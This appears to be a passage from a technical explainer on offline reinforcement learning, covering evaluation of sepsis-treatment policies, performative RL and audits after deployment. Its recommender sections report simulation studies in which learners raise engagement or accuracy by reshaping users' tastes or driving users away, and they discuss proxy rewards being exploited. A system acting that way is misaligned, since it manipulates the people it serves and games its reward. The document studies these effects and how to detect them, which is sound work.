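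1. **Calculate the effective sample size.** A common formula is (Σw)² / Σw². If ten patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 10, it gives 400 / 110, or 3.6 patients instead of 11. Designers should also compare the severity and length of stay of the heavily weighted patients with those of the whole group. If the effective sample is small, they can restrict the policy to decisions closer to current practice, or let it recommend several reasonable options in each state, so that more histories count.

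2. **Use several estimators, and test them on policies with known answers.** The doctors' own policy is the best test, because its value is simply the average recorded return. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, report that their policy beat the doctors on all three estimators they used, by 0.58, 0.66 and 0.30. But weighted importance sampling valued the doctors at 8.60 and fitted Q-evaluation valued them at 17.76. Since the estimators disagree by about 9 on a policy whose value the records show directly, differences of less than 1 mean little. Designers should also evaluate never treating, random treatment and policies from the wrong-reward test described earlier. The model that evaluates a policy should be separate from the one that selected it, as in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for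 Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*.

3. **Measure outcomes that the reward leaves out.** For sepsis, these include deaths after discharge, lasting organ damage, time on life support and whether treatment followed the patient's wishes. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a policy rewarded only for blood pressure could cause long-term harm through excessive doses of vasopressors. Designers can also vary the reward used for evaluation. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, did this with 138,240 policies for setting ventilators. At first 17,182 performed well, but 44% of those did poorly when the researchers changed the balance between short-term measurements and final outcomes. A policy that passes is less sensitive to that balance, but it could still exploit an error common to all versions of the reward.

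4. **Ask clinicians to review the policy's decisions, not just its average score.** They should see the cases where it departs most from practice, with enough history to judge why the doctors acted as they did. Gottesman and colleagues trained one policy that put too many patients on ventilators, and found that ventilation was the only treatment available to it. The overuse disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes changing a patient's recorded measurements in a controlled way and checking the policy's response against clinical guidelines. For example, a reviewer could lower the blood pressure and see whether the recommended vasopressor dose falls when it should rise. Reviewers also need to know how the recommendations will affect doctors. *Quantifying the impact of AI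 recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tests this with 24 patient scenarios, including some in which the AI Clinician's doses differ from those that doctors gave. Even a thorough review applies only to current practice, so designers need to repeat it when treatment standards change.

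## After deployment: when the environment no longer matches the data

A policy that passes every check before deployment can still fail months later, because the checks rely on old data. They assume stationarity, meaning that the starting population, the transition function P and the true reward r stay as they were when the data was logged, and that the proxy r̂ keeps the same relation to r. Four kinds of change can break this assumption, and they need different fixes.

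### How the environment moves away from the log

The population can drift for reasons unrelated to the policy, as when a video site gains younger viewers or a hospital takes over a closed clinic's patients. Drift is a common problem for recommender systems. *ELBO_TDS* (2025), which proposes a training method to cope with it, notes that models trained on past data often do worse in the next period.

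People can also respond to the policy itself. A viewer may stop clicking on cookery videos after finding that one click fills the page with recipes. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites surveys showing that users choose content strategically when they deal with recommendations. Keeping a comparison group on the old policy helps distinguish such a response from drift, since drift affects both groups while a response mainly affects people under the new policy. The comparison fails if one group influences the other, as when drug resistance spreads between patients in different groups.

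A proxy that tracked the true reward in the logged data can stop tracking it after deployment. Suppose that in the log, pupils in the tutoring program who scored 10 points higher on the quiz scored 5 points higher on an exam a year later. The program then starts choosing lessons that raise quiz scores, and pupils learn the quiz's format. Quiz scores rise by 10 points, but exam results stay the same. An audit of the original reward column would have found no fault, because quiz scores did predict exam results when the data was collected.

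Finally, the policy produces the next dataset. If the clinic treats every unwell patient at once, its new log contains no records of waiting. When the drug stops working, the log will record that treatment now earns 0 but contain no evidence about waiting. People who leave also disappear from the data. Suppose half of a site's 100 viewers rate its videos at 4 stars and half at 2, for an average of 3. If 40 of the dissatisfied viewers leave, the average rises to 3.67, although nobody likes the site any better.

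### Stable and optimal policies

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, gave a mathematical form to the case where the environment responds to the policy. Deploying a policy π turns the environment into M(π), which has its own rewards r_π and transitions P_π. Let V(π′, M(π)) be the return of policy π′ in the environment that π has created. Two definitions follow:

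- A performatively stable policy is the best policy for the environment it creates, so V(π, M(π)) is at least V(π′, M(π)) for every π′.
- A performatively optimal policy has the highest return once the environment has responded, so it maximises V(π, M(π)).

The usual practice in industry is repeated retraining. The designer deploys a policy, collects data from the changed environment, trains the best policy for those data, and deploys that one. The process settles only when it reaches a stable policy, meaning that retraining on the new data produces the same policy again.

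A stable policy need not be optimal. Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, *a* and *b*, where the policy takes *a* with probability θ. The reward is ½ − εθ for *a* and ½ + εθ for *b*, where ε is a small positive number. Action *b* has the higher reward whenever θ is above zero, so retraining always leads to *b*, and the only stable policy always takes *b*, for an average reward of ½ per step. Taking *a* a quarter of the time would raise the reward for *b* enough to bring the average to ½ + ε/8. Retraining misses this gain because each round optimizes the policy as if the current rewards were fixed.

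### Retraining in a small example

Suppose a video site chooses how intensively to send notifications, on a scale from 0 to 1. Users tire of notifications as they get used to them, so the payoff from an intensity *x* is

x × (1 − b × previous x) − x²/2,

where the previous *x* is the intensity that users have adapted to and *b* measures how strongly they react. The data from each round reflect the previous intensity. Setting the derivative to zero gives the next choice, x = 1 − b × previous x, or the nearest end of the scale if this falls outside it.

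Starting at 0 with b = 0.5, retraining gives the following choices. The payoff after adaptation uses the new intensity instead of the previous one.

| Round | Intensity | Predicted payoff | Payoff after users adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.195 | 0.234 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

The best fixed choice is 0.5, with a payoff of 0.25. Retraining reaches 0.5 in the second round and then moves away, because the payoff predicted from that round's data is higher at 0.75. At the limit, the predicted and measured payoffs agree exactly, so a designer who only compares the two will see no reason to change anything.

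Each round multiplies the distance from the stable choice by −b. With b = 1.2, the distance grows until the choices alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Every time the site tries an intensity of 1, it predicts a payoff of 0.5 and gets −0.7. A short trial would make this worse because it would measure the 0.5 payoff before users had adapted.

### When retraining converges

Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the environment responds smoothly and the learner uses a strong enough penalty. They assume that the rewards change by at most ε_r, and the transitions by at most ε_p, for each unit of change in the policy's occupancy. The learner subtracts λ/2 times the sum of the squared occupancies, here measured as discounted visit counts without the factor 1 − γ. With S states, their condition is

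λ > 12 × S^(3/2) × (2ε_r + 5S × ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

In the notification example, a penalty of λx²/2 changes the update to x = (1 − b × previous x) / (1 + λ), which converges if *b* is less than 1 + λ. With b = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, the choices settle at 0.37, with a payoff of 0.137. The unpenalised stable choice would be 0.455, with a payoff of 0.103, and the best fixed choice is 0.294, with a payoff of 0.147. The penalty makes the choices converge, and it also raises the payoff because lower intensities happen to be better here after users adapt, which would not be true in every problem.

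The general condition is too strict to be a useful design guide. With two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of only 0.01, λ must exceed about 41,000. The penalty would then be more than 500,000 for any policy, while the largest possible return is 10 if rewards are at most 1, so the learner would almost ignore the rewards. In practice, much weaker penalties can be enough. Mandal and colleagues simulated a grid world in which one agent steers and others can override its moves. With λ = 1, retraining settled when the other agents changed their behaviour smoothly, but not when they responded very abruptly.

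A designer can also take smaller steps. If the designer of the notification site with b = 1.2 moves only halfway to each newly calculated choice, the site's setting goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.45, then 0.455, which is almost exactly the stable choice. Mandal and colleagues prove a similar result for small gradient steps, again when the environment's sensitivity is limited.

### Environments that respond slowly

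People rarely adapt to a new policy all at once. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this by making the new environment depend on both the deployed policy and the previous environment. The paper compares three retraining schedules: after every round, every *k* rounds using only the last round's data, and every *k* rounds using a mix of data from all *k* rounds. The mixed schedule gives later rounds more weight. With *k* = 3 and a growth factor of 1.1, the three rounds supply 30%, 33% and 37% of the records.

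Waiting requires fewer retrainings, and in Rank and colleagues' theory it is the better choice when the environment depends much more on its own past than on the current policy. In that case, mixing data from different rounds also reduces the amount of data needed, because slightly old records are still nearly correct. In their simulated grid world, the mixed schedule settled fastest over 20 trials. However, they measured each policy's distance from the average of the last ten policies in the same run, which shows how quickly training settles but not how good the final policy is.

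Waiting longer between retrainings can also be harmful. Suppose the notification site has b = 1.2 and its users move halfway to the new intensity in each round. If the site retrains every round, it chooses intensities of 1, 0.4, 0.46 and then about 0.455, because the users' slow response damps the swings. If it retrains every four rounds, users adapt almost fully and its choices swing between 0 and about 0.93. Rank and colleagues' guarantees don't apply here because they require a stronger penalty.

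*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies learning when the environment responds abruptly. The learner deploys a mixture of policies and draws one at random for each episode. Such mixtures can always reach local stability, meaning that no change looks worthwhile when states are weighted by how often the current policies visit them. A locally stable mixture may still miss a much better policy that visits other states. Ruling this out requires a limit on how much the transitions can change, and even then some error remains that more training cannot remove. The theory also assumes that the environment reacts to the policy drawn, whereas a site's regular users would probably react to the mixture as a whole.

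### Aiming for the optimal policy

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first method that provably finds a nearly optimal policy in a polynomial number of steps. The method deploys pairs of slightly different policies, lets the environment respond to each, and moves towards the better one. Starting from the stable intensity of 0.667 with b = 0.5, the notification site could try 0.62 and 0.72. After users adapt, the rewards are 0.236 and 0.202, so the site would lower its intensity and repeat the process until it reached 0.5.

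The method needs an environment that responds smoothly to the policy, regular visits to every state, and a penalty that outweighs the environment's changes. The number of policies to evaluate grows roughly as the fourth power of the accuracy, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many evaluations. Each evaluation means deploying a policy and waiting for people to adapt. Chen and Huang tested the method only in simulation, where it did better than repeated retraining.

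A better search for the performatively optimal policy also makes a biased reward more dangerous, because that policy is rewarded for any change in people that raises the proxy reward, including changes they would not want. Researchers have studied this mainly in recommender systems.

### Recommenders in simulation

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether changing the training method could lead a recommender to alter its user base. In their simulation, seeing an article on a topic always increases a user's interest in that topic, and how often users return depends on how much the top article interests them. The recommender's task is to predict clicks. It can improve its predictions by learning about its users, or by changing their interests or driving some of them away until the rest are easier to predict.

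A simulation study compared ordinary training with population-based training, which runs 20 recommenders in parallel and regularly replaces the least accurate 20% with copies of the most accurate. Over 20 matched trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. At the same accuracy, it changed users more than ordinary training did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when accuracy was below 60%. Some change is inevitable in the simulation, so the result concerns only the difference between the training methods.

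Krueger and colleagues show that setting the discount factor to zero, so that the learner ignores later effects, can fail to remove the incentive. In a small test, "defecting" always adds ½ to the current reward but takes 1 from the next. A learner with a discount factor of zero should always defect, yet Q-learning cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner could not observe its previous action and tended to repeat that action, so cooperation often followed cooperation and looked better than it was. The previous action is a confounder, like severity of illness in the sepsis data, and a log from a policy that repeats its actions could mislead an offline learner in the same way.

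Their remedy was to rotate learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner benefits from its own earlier influence. This worked in the small tests but not in the recommender simulation.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how recommendations change what users like. Their simulated users start with similar tastes and gradually adopt tastes that the available content satisfies more easily. Carroll and colleagues compared a myopic recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over ten steps. They then scored the same choices by the users' initial preferences and by those the users would have developed with random recommendations.

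| Score | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | With penalty | With penalty, trained on a user model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.48 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 | 5.61 |
| By preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 | 4.43 |

Reinforcement learning got the most engagement by shifting users' tastes toward ones that made them more predictable. The content had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. Adding the two other scores to the training objective prevented most of this but reduced engagement.

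The last column matters most for offline learning, because Carroll and colleagues trained that recommender against a model of users fitted to logged choices. It did nearly as well as one trained directly on the simulated users. The same user model can estimate preference shifts before deployment, but it overestimated the harmful policy's score by initial preferences, predicting 1.28 when the true score was −0.08. It still ranked the penalised policy higher than the harmful one.

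Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes would increase the recommender's reward, and they gave the user model the correct rule for how preferences lead to choices. The results show that the incentive can have a large effect and that logs can help detect it, but not how often this happens in real recommenders. Users' initial preferences also aren't the true reward, since people often welcome a change in their tastes.

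### Recommenders in use

Field experiments provide better evidence that recommendations change people, but less evidence about why an algorithm makes those recommendations. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of the social network X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports a sample of 4,965 people, who answered surveys before and after.

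*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved users' opinions to the right. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. The University of St.Gallen explains that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was turned off.

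This asymmetry may explain an earlier null result. As Bocconi University notes, researchers who worked with Meta at the time of the 2020 US election switched off Facebook's algorithm and could detect no change in users' political attitudes. If an algorithm's effects last after it is turned off, then turning it off cannot show what those effects were. The X experiment does not show that the algorithm's reason for promoting those accounts was that changing people's views would raise engagement.

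Other field studies examine how deployment affects the next dataset. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign meant to weaken a recommender's engagement loops. The campaign changed users' behaviour, and the algorithm updated on the resulting data. Its later recommendations reinforced the loops, an effect that an evaluation ending with the campaign would have missed.

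Feedback does not always narrow what people see. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users in which better recommendations moved viewing from the most popular titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones. The better recommendations also increased total viewing and users' reliance on recommendations. With greater reliance, the next log depends more on the policy and less on what people would have found for themselves.

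### Does conservative training make later hacking worse?

Many developers let a policy keep learning after offline training, which raises the question of whether pessimism helps at that stage. The contrary finding by Sahoo and colleagues, described earlier, rests on three damage scores for direct preference optimisation, which were 31.1 at a penalty strength β of 0.31, 43.0 at 1.00 and 145.8 at 2.38.

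These three numbers are weak evidence. Three results can fall in six orders, so a perfect increasing order would arise by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless give a p-value below 0.05, and they report no repeat runs to show how much the scores vary.

The damage score is also hard to interpret. It comes from a gap:

gap = proxy score / starting proxy score − true score / starting true score.

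A positive gap means the proxy has risen more than the true score, relative to where each began, and a negative gap means the true score has done relatively better. The measured gaps were mostly negative. Sahoo and colleagues read this as the proxy overestimating performance, which contradicts their own formula. The damage score adds up only the positive gaps, so it ignores most of the gaps they measured.

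In the least conservative run, the gap fell as low as −3 million. The most likely cause is that the true score started at zero. The formula adds a tiny constant (about 0.00000012 in standard single-precision arithmetic) to avoid dividing by zero, so a later accuracy of 36% would appear as 3 million. The largest change in the results would then be an improvement in solving mathematics problems.

The design doesn't isolate the offline stage either. β also sets the strength of the penalty during online training, so the three runs differed in both stages. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the result to a loss of variety in the responses, but their measure of variety ranged only from 0.81 to 0.82 across the three models. Their appendix proves that a higher β should increase variety, which contradicts the proposition the proof is meant to support.

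The claim could still be true, but the study gives no good reason to choose a weaker offline penalty. A proper test would vary only the offline penalty, repeat each run several times, and report the raw proxy and true scores.

### Auditing true outcomes

Designers cannot detect a proxy score's bias from the score alone, so they need to measure the true reward for a random sample of cases throughout deployment. A tutoring program could give some pupils an independent exam, and a clinic could follow some patients for a year. Volunteers are a poor substitute for a random sample, because people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, and people who have left the program won't answer.

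The sample does not need to be large. If 80% of patients normally recover, a sample of 400 has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so a drop to 75% would usually be visible. With 100 patients the standard error is 4 points, and the same drop could easily be due to chance.

Comparing the audit with the proxy score, and with a group still on the old policy, helps to identify the cause of a problem.

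| Proxy score | Audited true outcome | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Below the prediction from the start | Poor from the start | Too little data or a poor function class |
| As predicted | Poor from the start | Reward bias in the log |
| Steady or rising | Falls later | The proxy no longer tracks the true reward |
| Falls in both groups | Falls in both groups | Population drift |
| Falls only under the new policy | Falls only under the new policy | People are responding to the policy |

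A fault can have several causes at once, and designers will discover it late if they rely on slow outcomes such as exam results. They can find it sooner through a weekly review of the cases with the highest proxy scores, which are likely to include any exploit.

### Keeping some decisions random

Randomising a small share of decisions keeps the next log informative. Suppose the clinic waits on a random 5% of unwell days and treats on the rest. While the drug works, this lowers the return only from 18 to about 17.96. If the drug stops working, 1,000 unwell days will include about 50 records of waiting, enough to show that waiting now earns more. The clinic should randomise only among options its doctors consider acceptable and record the probability of each choice, so that off-policy evaluation doesn't have to estimate it.

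Mandal and colleagues' theory gives a reason not to make this share too small. Each retraining is an offline learning problem with the deployed policy as the behaviour policy. The number of records needed grows with the square of the best new policy's concentrability coefficient. If a rarely tried action determines that coefficient, trying it 10% of the time instead of 5% roughly halves the coefficient and cuts the records needed to about a quarter.

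To detect slow changes in people's habits, the designer must keep whole groups of users on different policies for months, because randomising single decisions will not reveal them. Randomness may also benefit users directly. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a theoretical model in which a small amount of randomness tends to improve long-term satisfaction by helping people discover new tastes.

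### Rules for retraining and withdrawal

Designers should decide before deployment what will trigger retraining. If the population has drifted, newer records are usually enough. If the proxy no longer tracks the true reward, retraining on it will make the policy better at the wrong task, so designers have to correct the reward first. If people are responding to the policy, changing it in smaller steps reduces the risk of swings like those in the notification example. Designers should label every record with the policy that produced it and whether a special campaign was running, so that they can weight or exclude it later.

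Withdrawal needs a numerical threshold too, such as an audited recovery rate clearly below that of the comparison group. The threshold must allow for repeated checks. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a policy with no fault has a 93% chance of triggering at least one alarm in a year. Lowering the weekly chance to 0.1% reduces the yearly chance to about 5%, but real problems will then take longer to confirm. A single severe harm, such as a death, may justify suspending the policy while someone investigates.

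The designer also needs a fallback that staff can still operate, which may be difficult if doctors have relied on the system for years. Going back to the old policy does not restore the old environment. Users of X kept following the accounts its algorithm had promoted, and bacteria that have become resistant to a drug may stay resistant after doctors stop prescribing it. The old policy may therefore not perform as it did before, so the audits should continue after the switch.
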